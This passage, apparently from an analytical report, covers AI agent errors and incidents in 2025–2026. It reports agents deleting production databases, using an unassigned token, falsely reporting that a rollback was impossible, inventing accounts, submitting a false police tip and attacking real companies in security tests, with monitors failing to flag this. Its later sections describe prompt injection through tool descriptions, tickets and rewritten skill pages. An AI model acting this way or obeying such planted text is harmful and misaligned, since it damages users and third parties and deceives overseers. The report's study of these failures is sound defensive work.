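Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of thirteen models, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the faulty runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors were much harder to locate. Five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet highest at 19.4%. GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below the 7.2% for random guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out the changing state of an external system to spot these errors, whereas it can often recognise a reasoning error from the text alone.

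Longer runs made the search harder too. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. Showing it the log one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

The figures probably understate what models could do with typical logs, because Liu and colleagues had four models examine every run beforehand and removed the easy ones, on which all four agreed. Human annotators also found the task difficult, agreeing on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

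Newer models did better on a newer test. In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues inserted errors into real agent runs so that they knew where each error began. On the English runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the first wrong step in 76.2% of faulty cases and GPT-5.4 in 73.3%. On the Chinese runs, the figures were 54.9% and 57.1%. Judging whether a run contained any error was not much easier. GPT-5.4 was right 72.4% of the time in English but only 50.5% in Chinese, about the same as guessing.

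Part of the apparent improvement since January may be due to inserted errors sometimes being easier to spot than an agent's own. Qiu and colleagues also trained two small models on their data. Both improved on the project's own test but got worse on outside agent runs from *AgentHallu*, so they seem to have learned what inserted errors look like. The study does not give separate accuracy figures for tool-use errors, so it does not show how far current models have improved on the 11.6%.

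### How errors add up over a long task

Errors that are hard to find matter more as tasks get longer. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate per step puts at least one error in about 18% of 20-step tasks, about 39% of 50-step tasks and about 63% of 100-step tasks. The chance of at least one error in *n* steps with an error rate of *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To keep that chance below 5% over 50 steps, an agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

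This calculation is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because some errors share a cause and so are not independent. For example, one 50-step task in a hundred might call a renamed tool at every step, and the model might get all those calls wrong but make no other mistakes. The average error rate would still be 1% per step, but only 1% of the tasks would contain any errors, and each of those would contain 50.

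Real habits are less extreme, but they still concentrate errors. Qi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small models to detect conflicts between the tool a model prefers and the one available. Among conflicting cases, the models chose a wrong tool less than 20% of the time in the lowest-scoring fifth and about 80% of the time in the highest-scoring fifth. A company that tests its agent only on familiar tools would miss most of these failures.

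Errors also cause other errors, because later steps build on any wrong result in the agent's history. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, a position paper by engineers at Google, call this the "Snowball Effect" and warn that fluent reasoning can hide it, because each step looks logical on its own. The effect changes how much goes wrong after the first error, but not the chance of that error, which depends on how the agent performs while its history is still error-free.

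Gurram measured the effect by running the same model on the same task twice. In one run, the test software intercepted the first tool call and changed one argument to a plausible wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then continued with the result. Across 1,085 pairs, the change raised the share of wrong final results from 52.4% to 74.5%. Many calls never ran, partly because the software did not tell the models what arguments the tools expected. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong final results rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

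The measured increase depended heavily on the scoring method. A panel of three language models, judging the same 1,085 pairs, found an increase of only 2.5 percentage points. The judges had task descriptions but not the correct answers, so they could not tell whether a reported temperature came from the right city. Gurram instead used a program that checked the calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer.

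Agents sometimes recovered. In the group where the altered call ran cleanly, the models had completed 277 tasks correctly without interference. With the altered argument, they completed 91 of these and failed 186. The checking program required the right arguments, so the agent must have made the correct call at some point in each of those 91 runs. As a rough illustration, if agents repaired a third of their errors this way, the 39% chance of an error over 50 steps would become a 28% chance of an unrepaired one.

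Recovery from a real confabulation is probably harder than in the experiment, where the model had asked for London and received Manchester, so the mismatch was visible. When a model invents an order number, the result matches the request and nothing looks wrong. Recovery also depends on what the tool does. After a mistaken `lookup_order` call, the agent can look up the right order, but a second `issue_refund` call pays the right customer without recovering the money from the wrong one.

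## 2025 and 2026: incidents in which agents damaged systems or gave false reports

In Gurram's experiment, the test software changed an argument on purpose, so the source of the error was known. Real incidents leave less evidence, usually what the owner posted, what the supplier admitted and how the agent explained itself when asked. An agent may have acted on a false belief, broken a rule in its instructions or given a false report, and some incidents combine these faults.

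### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software on request. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). A code freeze was also in force, meaning that nobody was supposed to alter the software. The agent still deleted the production database, which is the live database rather than a copy used for development.

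The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved version, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either fabricated its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The false report could have done more harm than the deletion, because a more trusting customer might have given up on data that still existed.

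The agent had also produced fake data. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies and invented about 4,000 user accounts. The newsletter describes the accounts as an attempt to hide the damage, but their existence does not establish that motive. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of motive, because a model generates explanations of its actions in the same way as any other text.

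Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

The second deletion took place on Friday, April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a startup whose software car rental companies use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. One call to Railway, the company that hosted the data, had taken nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

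The agent was doing a routine job when it ran into a credential problem in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Botcrawl reports that it searched unrelated files, found an access token for Railway and used it to delete the wrong storage volume. The agent seems to have wrongly believed that the deletion would fix the staging problem without affecting the live business. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this kind of access, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*

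When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. Crane doesn't report any false statement like the one the Replit agent made about recovery. The Verge advises taking some details "with a grain of salt" because they come from the chatbot, but the evidence for the deletion doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, although a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The Verge later reported that PocketOS had recovered the data.

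Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two suppliers. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more weight on PocketOS's decision to use the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. Both explanations are plausible. The token had broader permissions than its owner knew, a single call could delete both the data and its backups, and the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

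### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about a murder. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases. The model filled in and submitted the form for one of the murders listed there.

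The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. No detective followed it up, and nothing needed to be restored. The police department still objected, pointing out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

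Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, has a category for cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. It attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

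Persistence fits some of Anthropic's other categories better, such as accessing data that required a fee or using link-shortening services to get around a limit on fetching pages. Nothing in the accounts of the Philadelphia case suggests that the model met an obstacle. The task called for made-up examples on live websites, and this website had real people at the other end.

### Security tests that reached real companies

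Anthropic's most serious cases also began as tests. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

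| Model | Mistaken belief, as the model stated it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants | It broke into unrelated organisations' systems and stopped when it recognised a real company |
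| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the fictional target's name was part of the exercise | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has done only a preliminary review of that incident. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and Anthropic notified all affected parties. Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal what they had done.

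When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

The new evidence included a comparison of Mythos 5 during the incident with fresh copies of the same model. Researchers showed the copies each tool result separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded this only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but usually explained it away or ignored the question. At one point it reasoned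 that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

If a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by returning to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, editing the evidence and letting the model continue. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet reduced uploads by the original route to zero, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs.

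The internal research model's behaviour depended more on whether it believed the environment was real. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not, partly because it interpreted the evidence with a similar bias. It stopped once it recognised a real company, but this may have been luck, since only 5.5% of reruns from that point stopped within ten actions. Every rerun stopped when the researchers inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the environment was real, and none stopped when they inserted a statement that it was simulated.

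The same model had kept searching after its assigned target went offline. In another experiment, Anthropic gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and it gave up in every run within four turns of finding the target gone. Much of the damage may therefore have occurred because the original exercise gave the model no way to end the task.

Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission to attack the company and almost never questioned this. It never mistook the company for a simulation. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made it much less likely to continue, which suggests that it falsely believed it had permission and failed to check.

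Anthropic summarizes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It is assessing its own products, but the findings are unflattering and it has published the Mythos 5 transcript. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Which cases were confabulation?

The cases look quite different once their causes are side by side:

| Case | False belief | Known rule broken | False report |
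|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not established for the deletion | Yes, the freeze and the order to ask first | Yes, about recovery |
| PocketOS | Probably, about what the deletion would affect | Yes, by the agent's own later account | None described |
| Philadelphia tip | Not established | Unclear | Yes, to the police |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated, but a weak explanation | No explicit limit on targets | No concealment found |
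| Internal research model | Yes, after biased reasoning | No explicit limit on targets | No concealment found |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, about permission | No explicit limit on targets | No concealment found |

The Replit agent's statement about the rollback is the clearest confabulation here, because it was confident, false, and something the agent could have checked. The invented accounts also qualify if the agent presented them as real. The deletion is harder to classify. It counts under the Berkeley group's definition because the action was unfaithful to the instructions, but that definition does not distinguish an agent that misreads a rule from one that reads it correctly and breaks it.

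At PocketOS, confabulation may explain the choice of volume, if the agent filled a gap in its knowledge with a guess. It doesn't explain why the agent searched unrelated files or used a token it found there. An agent that knew exactly how Railway's storage worked would probably have left the production data intact, but it might still have used the token for something else.

The Philadelphia tip was false and the model had no basis for it, but inventing things was part of its assignment. The model's fault was submitting the tip. If it had drafted the same text and left the form unsent, Anthropic would have had an ordinary made-up example.

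The cybersecurity cases show that the Berkeley definition does not settle whether an agent should follow its instructions or its observations when the two conflict. An agent that faithfully uses a wrong price from a supplier's database is not confabulating, and the Claude models likewise began with a false statement from the people running the test. But their observations then contradicted their instructions, so any action they took would be unfaithful to one or the other. An agent about to damage somebody's system should surely follow its observations, or at least stop and ask.

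### What the word can hide

According to a second-hand account in the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, a Replit spokesperson blamed the July 2025 incident on "hallucinations". That is a natural explanation for a company to give, but it omits the agent's permissions, which were at fault whatever the agent believed. Blaming a hallucination makes the incident sound like the result of a defect that comes with language models and that no customer or supplier could have prevented. Separating the development and production databases, one of Masad's remedies, would not make the agent's beliefs more accurate, but it would keep an agent working on development from reaching production data.

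The word "confabulation" can also hide recklessness. Anthropic's July account of its own incidents made the attack sound like an honest mistake by explaining that the model thought it was in a simulation. Later experiments showed that Mythos 5 often went ahead after acknowledging that the target might be real. An investigator who blamed only the mistaken belief would have recommended giving the model clearer evidence that the target was real, but such evidence barely changed its behaviour.

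Software that monitors agents can make the same error. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing it touched was real.

Dishonesty is harder to establish. When researchers paused Mythos 5 and asked about possible harm, it acknowledged some risk of harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note. When it conceded a risk, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or narrowed its actions. Anthropic concludes that, because these answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. But the wording of the questions also affected the answers, and the company did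 not find that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity gave only weak hints of hidden doubt.

Headlines about the Replit agent used words like "lies" and "rogue", which assume a motive that nobody has demonstrated. "Confabulation" avoids that assumption, but the label alone doesn't explain why an agent acted as it did. Anthropic used a better test, correcting the model's belief to see whether its action changed. That requires a full transcript and access to the model, and a customer who has lost a database will rarely have both.

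Bad permissions should not excuse an agent's actions. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also holds that Claude should behave well when other defences fail. The token available to the agent at PocketOS was badly scoped, but the agent still went looking for it.

### What incidents cannot show about frequency

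These cases don't show how often agents go wrong. Public cases probably over-represent sudden, visible damage and under-represent small errors and false reports that somebody believed. Lemkin and Crane each had an audience and lost something they were bound to notice. Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI. A few days after the Replit story, Vanlightly came across another case of obvious loss, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was just trying it out. A refund to the wrong customer is much easier to miss, and the Philadelphia tip sat in a spam folder until the company responsible reported it.

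The public accounts also don't give the number of production databases agents have worked on, so we can't tell from them how often agents delete one. Two deletions could be out of a thousand databases or ten million.

The incident rate in Anthropic's searches depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The company's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That scan found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run per 23,500 transcripts, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither rate measures the chance that a model will attack a real system after somebody connects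 it to one by mistake, because that calculation would have to include only runs in which such a mistake occurred.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a scan of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The company found that models had exploited various faults in the test environments, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. The four incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner, so a good record in the internal environments was little guide to what would happen in the partner's.

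Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose text is AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin's rollback worked. A similar OECD entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task" and omits the unrelated files and the token. Anyone counting incidents from these summaries would record the Replit loss as permanent and misunderstanding as the cause of the PocketOS deletion.

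Controlled tests can measure how often agents misbehave, but the rates apply only to the conditions tested. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The exercise had no solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A shop would still have to test its refund agent on refunds to learn how often it will misbehave.

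## 2025 and 2026: tool servers, skills and plugins as value-chain components

In most of these incidents, the tools worked as their makers intended and the agent misused them. An agent can also do harm because a third-party component is flawed or malicious. NIST's 2024 examples of this value-chain risk were all components chosen before release, but over the next two years agents came to depend more on run-time components.

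Tool servers spread first, after Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the protocol had more than 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits. Skills came later and multiplied faster. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ninefold increase in public skills over three months. On June 6, 2026, the SkillsMP registry listed 1.64 million skills. It collects every public skill file on GitHub, so many of these may have no users.

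In coding agents, a plugin can now bundle skills with the settings that connect an agent to tool servers. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published a common format for these bundles in August 2026. One installation can therefore add instructions, scripts and outside connections. Red Hat (2026) warns in its security advice on plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that nothing in a plugin runs in isolation and that every component has all the permissions of the user who installed it.

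### What a tool server can do to an agent

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, December 2025), a review of MCP security, describes attacks through a server's tool descriptions, the results it returns and the third-party software it runs on.

A hostile tool description can work even if the model never uses the tool, because the model receives every description before it makes any call. The shop might connect a harmless-looking currency converter whose description contains an instruction to copy the customer's address into every refund note. The shop's staff could easily miss the instruction, because many MCP clients do not display full tool definitions. Acharya and Gupta cite a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a "Fact of the Day" tool could extract a user's entire WhatsApp chat history.

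They also cite a benchmark, MCPTox, in which such attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. They explain this by arguing that a model that follows instructions well also follows hostile ones. o1-mini dates from 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

One server can also interfere with another. If two connected servers both offer a tool called `send_email`, a message may go out through the wrong server, and the agent and its user may both attribute it to the trusted one.

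A tool's result is text too, and it can carry an attack even when the server isn't malicious. Gaire and colleagues recount a 2025 case involving Supabase, a database service. An attacker posing as an ordinary customer filed a support ticket that contained instructions for an AI agent. The support staff had no access to the table of secret tokens the attacker wanted, but a developer's coding assistant did, because its MCP connection used a credential that bypasses the database's access rules. When the developer asked to see the latest ticket, the assistant read the instructions, fetched the tokens and posted them in the ticket thread, where the attacker could read them.

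The server in this case worked as intended when it returned the ticket and ran the queries. The weak point was the credential, since read-only access would have prevented the assistant from posting anything. Gaire and colleagues present the case as a real incident, but they rely on write-ups by two security companies, Pomerium and General Analysis, and name no organisation that lost data.

Many tool servers are npm or PyPI packages that depend on other packages. An attacker who tampers with one of these dependencies can change what the server does without touching the server's own code. Gaire and colleagues argue that this can do more damage than in an ordinary application, because MCP tools often run with the AI system's permissions and may be able to read private conversations or internal databases. Honest mistakes can also make servers unsafe. The security company Equixly found that more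 than 43% of the MCP servers it tested made unsafe calls to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Such calls can let an outsider run code on the machine. The review does not give the number of servers tested, so the percentage is hard to generalise from.

A server can also change after somebody has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The review lists four causes, taken from earlier work by Bhatt and colleagues: the operator can alter the server's code at any time, clients do not keep checking it, a change does not trigger a new request for approval, and users already trust the tool. The shop can keep an approved copy of a program that runs on its own machine, but it has no such control over a service that runs on somebody else's. People call both "MCP servers", and Gaire and colleagues warn that the shared name gives users a false idea of what they are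 exposing.

Security tests rarely cover such changes. Of the three MCP benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compared, only one covers tools that change after approval, and only partly. None covers attacks that compromise a package the server depends on. A good score on these benchmarks therefore does not show that an agent is safe from either risk.

### What an ordinary inventory misses

NIST's 2024 profile suggested that organisations keep an inventory of third parties. For software, the usual inventory is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages in a product. Programs generate it from the files where developers declare the packages and versions they use. When somebody discovers a dangerous flaw in a package, a company can search its lists to find which of its products contain the package.

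Developers rarely declare what their skills depend on. Jia and colleagues downloaded 1.43 million skills and found dependency fields in only 1.40% of them, although 36.60% depended on a package, another skill or an outside service. Only about a fifth of the skills had a version number of their own. Dependencies usually appear in a skill's instructions or scripts, for example in a line about installing a package or handing part of the job to another skill.

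To measure how much ordinary tools miss, the researchers labelled every dependency in 500 skills by hand and ran five standard inventory generators on the same files. Each generator found between 39% and 66% of the packages but no skills or services, which it wasn't designed to detect. Overall, the generators found 11% to 18% of the dependencies. The researchers chose the sample to include plenty of each kind of dependency, so the overall figure would differ for a typical collection of skills. Their own program, which also analyses the written instructions, found 98% of the dependencies.

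Even with better detection, an inventory describes a system only on the day somebody compiled it, while a run-time component can differ from one task to the next. If a skill's instructions call for installing a package without specifying a version, the version depends on when and where the agent runs the command. A remote tool server's code can change completely while its inventory entry stays the same. Even the researchers' program records only that a skill uses an outside service, not what that service depends on. The shop could therefore have a complete and accurate list that includes its payment server and still not know what code handles the payments.

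An ordinary inventory is still useful. It lists the packages in the agent's own software and in any tool server the shop runs, which are the parts the shop can update. With a list of outside services, even one without versions, the shop knows which suppliers to contact and which connections to cut after an incident. Jia and colleagues made their output compatible with the two main inventory standards, so a company could add skills and services to the lists it already keeps.

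### What skills inherit from other skills

A skill can cause an agent to load components that the skill's author never mentioned. A skill called `windows-95-web-designer` declared no packages and named three other skills, which referred to others in turn. Jia and colleagues counted 1,938 components in the whole chain, including 1,754 packages.

Chains this long are rare, and the median skill with dependencies has half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones. But hidden packages are fairly common, with 22.42% of skills that have dependencies acquiring packages only through other skills. The package `rimraf`, which deletes files and folders, appears directly in 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it. Someone who reviewed one of those 5,160 by reading only its own files would not know that it could bring in a file-deletion tool.

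Skills are also hard to tell apart. More than half (58.73%) share a name with another skill, and almost all of these namesakes have different contents. Developers often copy a skill into their own collection, and the copy has no record of its source or version. If the original author later fixes a fault, or a registry removes the skill as malicious, the copies don't change. Jia and colleagues found copies of `clawhub1`, which security researchers had already reported as malicious, in another developer's repository, where other skills could still depend on it. They alerted the developers.

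Skills can also inherit package dependencies from other skills. Attackers compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, in a documented supply-chain attack. The researchers found 3,413 skills that could lead an agent to install Axios, and 98.01% of them had inherited the dependency. The installation instructions did not specify a version, so an agent might install a safe release or a compromised one.

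These numbers measure possible exposure, because the study counts optional dependencies and an agent following one skill may never open the others it refers to. Most of the study's danger signs are also text patterns that could be innocent. Only 194 of the 1.43 million skills led to a publicly reported malicious skill, 26 of them solely through a dependency.

### How common a flaw is and how dangerous it is

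In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (November 2026) searched all 48,682 skills that the registry ClawHub held in March for mistakes by honest skill authors that an outsider could exploit. The attacker in their model controls only something that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and cannot alter the skill, the registry or the user's request.

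One example is a business travel skill. The agent takes a destination from an email and inserts it into a command, and the skill's code passes the text to the operating system unchecked. An attacker can write an email in which the "city" contains another command. If the agent passes it on, that command runs with the user's permissions and can read the login tokens and passengers' identity numbers that the skill stores. A programmer writing the same code for a conventional application might have relied on developers to supply sensible arguments, but a skill's arguments can come from strangers.

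The researchers compared flaws of this kind, in a skill's own code, with outdated packages that have publicly known flaws. They scanned automatically, reviewed the flagged skills by hand and then tried out attacks on a small selection in a sandbox:

| | Package with a known flaw | Flaw in the skill's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Skills the scan flagged | 1,555 | 848 |
| Skills with a confirmed path from the agent's input to the flaw | 47 | 315 |
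| Sandbox attacks that succeeded | 0 of 14 | 21 of 22 |

Packages produced almost twice as many alerts as the skills' own code, but the skills' own code had nearly seven times as many flaws that an attacker's text could reach. About half the skills whose packages the researchers could identify had a package with a known flaw, but only 3.0% of those affected had one that the agent's input could reach. Often the skill listed a package but never loaded it, or loaded it but never used the vulnerable function. For instance, three of the sandbox cases involved an image-processing library with a flaw in a function that none of the three skills calls. Even among the 47, only five had flaws of the types that are more serious for an agent, such as those that let an attacker run code. Many of the others could only crash a program or make it loop endlessly.

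The 315 skills are about 0.65% of the registry. The label "exploitable" should be read cautiously, because the sandbox fed the attack straight into each skill and the researchers picked those cases to cover different types of flaw. In a more realistic test on 200 randomly chosen flagged skills, they planted the attacker's command in material that an agent based on GPT-4o-mini processed. The agent ran the command in 97 of the 200 cases, but in only 10 did it run through the skill's own flaw. In almost all the others, the agent had pasted the attacker's text into its own command line, and its shell executed the text before the skill started. This happened with both faulty and sound skills.

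GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. In a trial on five skills, the larger GPT-4o refused values that were recognisably code. Li and colleagues expect stronger models to block more of the obvious attacks, but not values that look like ordinary arguments, such as a web address or a date. The exact percentages will not apply to current agents, but there should still be a distinction between a flaw in a component and a flaw in how the agent calls it.

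The potential damage also depends on what else the component can do. Of 264 exploitable skills the researchers examined, 46% both read a secret, such as a password or key, and sent data over the network. One injected command in such a skill could steal a credential.

Li and colleagues left malicious releases out of their count because a hostile package can act as soon as the agent installs or loads it, whereas a known flaw does nothing until an attacker's input reaches it. The 3.0% figure is therefore no reassurance about malicious packages. The inherited axios installations belong to this separate risk from malicious packages.

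Published estimates of how many skills are unsafe vary widely because they count different things. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, a category that included exposed passwords as well as malware. It also cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. One attacker was responsible for more than half of those 157.

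### Components that changed after review

Reviewing a component once does not protect users if it can change afterwards. In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated this with a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which supposedly built web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR first made the skill look trustworthy by submitting it to a GitHub collection that about 36,000 users had starred. The maintainers accepted it within days, and the skill then appeared to have those stars itself. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

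The skill contained no harmful code. Its instructions were to install a software kit using the documentation at an outside address, which looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. During scanning, the link led to the real Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same access to copy files.

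AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. No one else has confirmed this number, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. The method is better established, since another security company, Trail of Bits, had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. The Hacker News also reports that real attackers had spent months submitting clean skills and keeping the harmful part on an outside site.

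An agent that has loaded a hostile skill will often obey it. Vaughan cites an August 2026 study in which Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time against Google's Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% of the time against Qwen Code. These rates apply only after the skill has reached the agent, so they can't be used to estimate how many users are in danger.

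A marketplace can guard against later changes to a plugin by pinning it, which means recording the exact version that somebody reviewed. It identifies that version by its commit hash, a string of characters that the version-control system Git computes from the contents, so a change to any file produces a different hash. In September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how four major coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) handled pinned plugins.

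Trent explains that the agents asked for the pinned hash but never verified that the code they received matched it. An attacker could give a Git branch (a line of development) the pinned hash as its name and make it the default. The agent then fetched the attacker's code while reporting that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a similar weakness. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on a user's machine without the user doing anything.

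The message reporting a successful installation was false in much the same way as an agent's false report of a refund. But ordinary program code produced it, so a more truthful model would not have helped.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the attacker as the owner of the plugin's repository. That excludes most strangers but includes an author who turns hostile and anyone who takes over an author's account. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* puts the number of affected agents in the millions. Like the 26,000, this is the company's own figure, and it counts agents with the flaw, whether or not anyone attacked them. AIR built working demonstrations in May, and Trent mentions no real attack that used the method.

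### Who can see a fault and who can fix it

Four parties share responsibility for these components: the author, the registry that distributes them, the maker of the agent, and the deployer, such as the shop. The party that notices a fault often has no power to repair it:

| Fault | Who is best placed to see it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code in a skill | The author, or a registry that reviews code | The author |
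| Outdated package in a skill | The author, or a registry that checks versions | The author |
| Outside page rewritten after a scan | A deployer that monitors what its agent fetches | The owner of the page, who may be the attacker |
| Changed code on a remote tool server | The server's operator | The server's operator |
| Pinned version not verified | The agent's maker, or an outside researcher | The agent's maker |
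| Credential with too much access | The deployer | The deployer |

Authors have the most direct control over a skill but often leave known flaws in place. On ClawHub, 78.3% of the skills with a vulnerable package had at least one flaw that was already public when the author published the skill. Such flaws had been public for a median of 676 days, and a corrected version of the package almost always existed. Six months after their first snapshot, Li and colleagues found that authors had removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, although they had updated 55% of the affected skills. Attackers can reach few of these packages, which limits the harm. But the 315 skills with flaws in their own code also depend on their authors for repairs, and given this record, there is little reason to expect them soon.

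Li and colleagues recommend that registries examine package versions at publication and give priority to flaws in a skill's own code. They also suggest grouping near-identical copies so that one warning covers them all. These measures would catch many unintentional flaws, but they would not have caught AIR's test skill, because its harmful part was on a website outside the registry. Removing a skill from the listing also does not delete it from the machines of people who have already installed it.

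The agent's maker can sometimes protect users from a whole class of faults. Li and colleagues reran the 97 successful attacks after changing the agent to pass each argument to the skill as plain text instead of sending the whole command through a shell. The share of attacks that worked fell from 94.8% to 10.3%, without any change to the skills.

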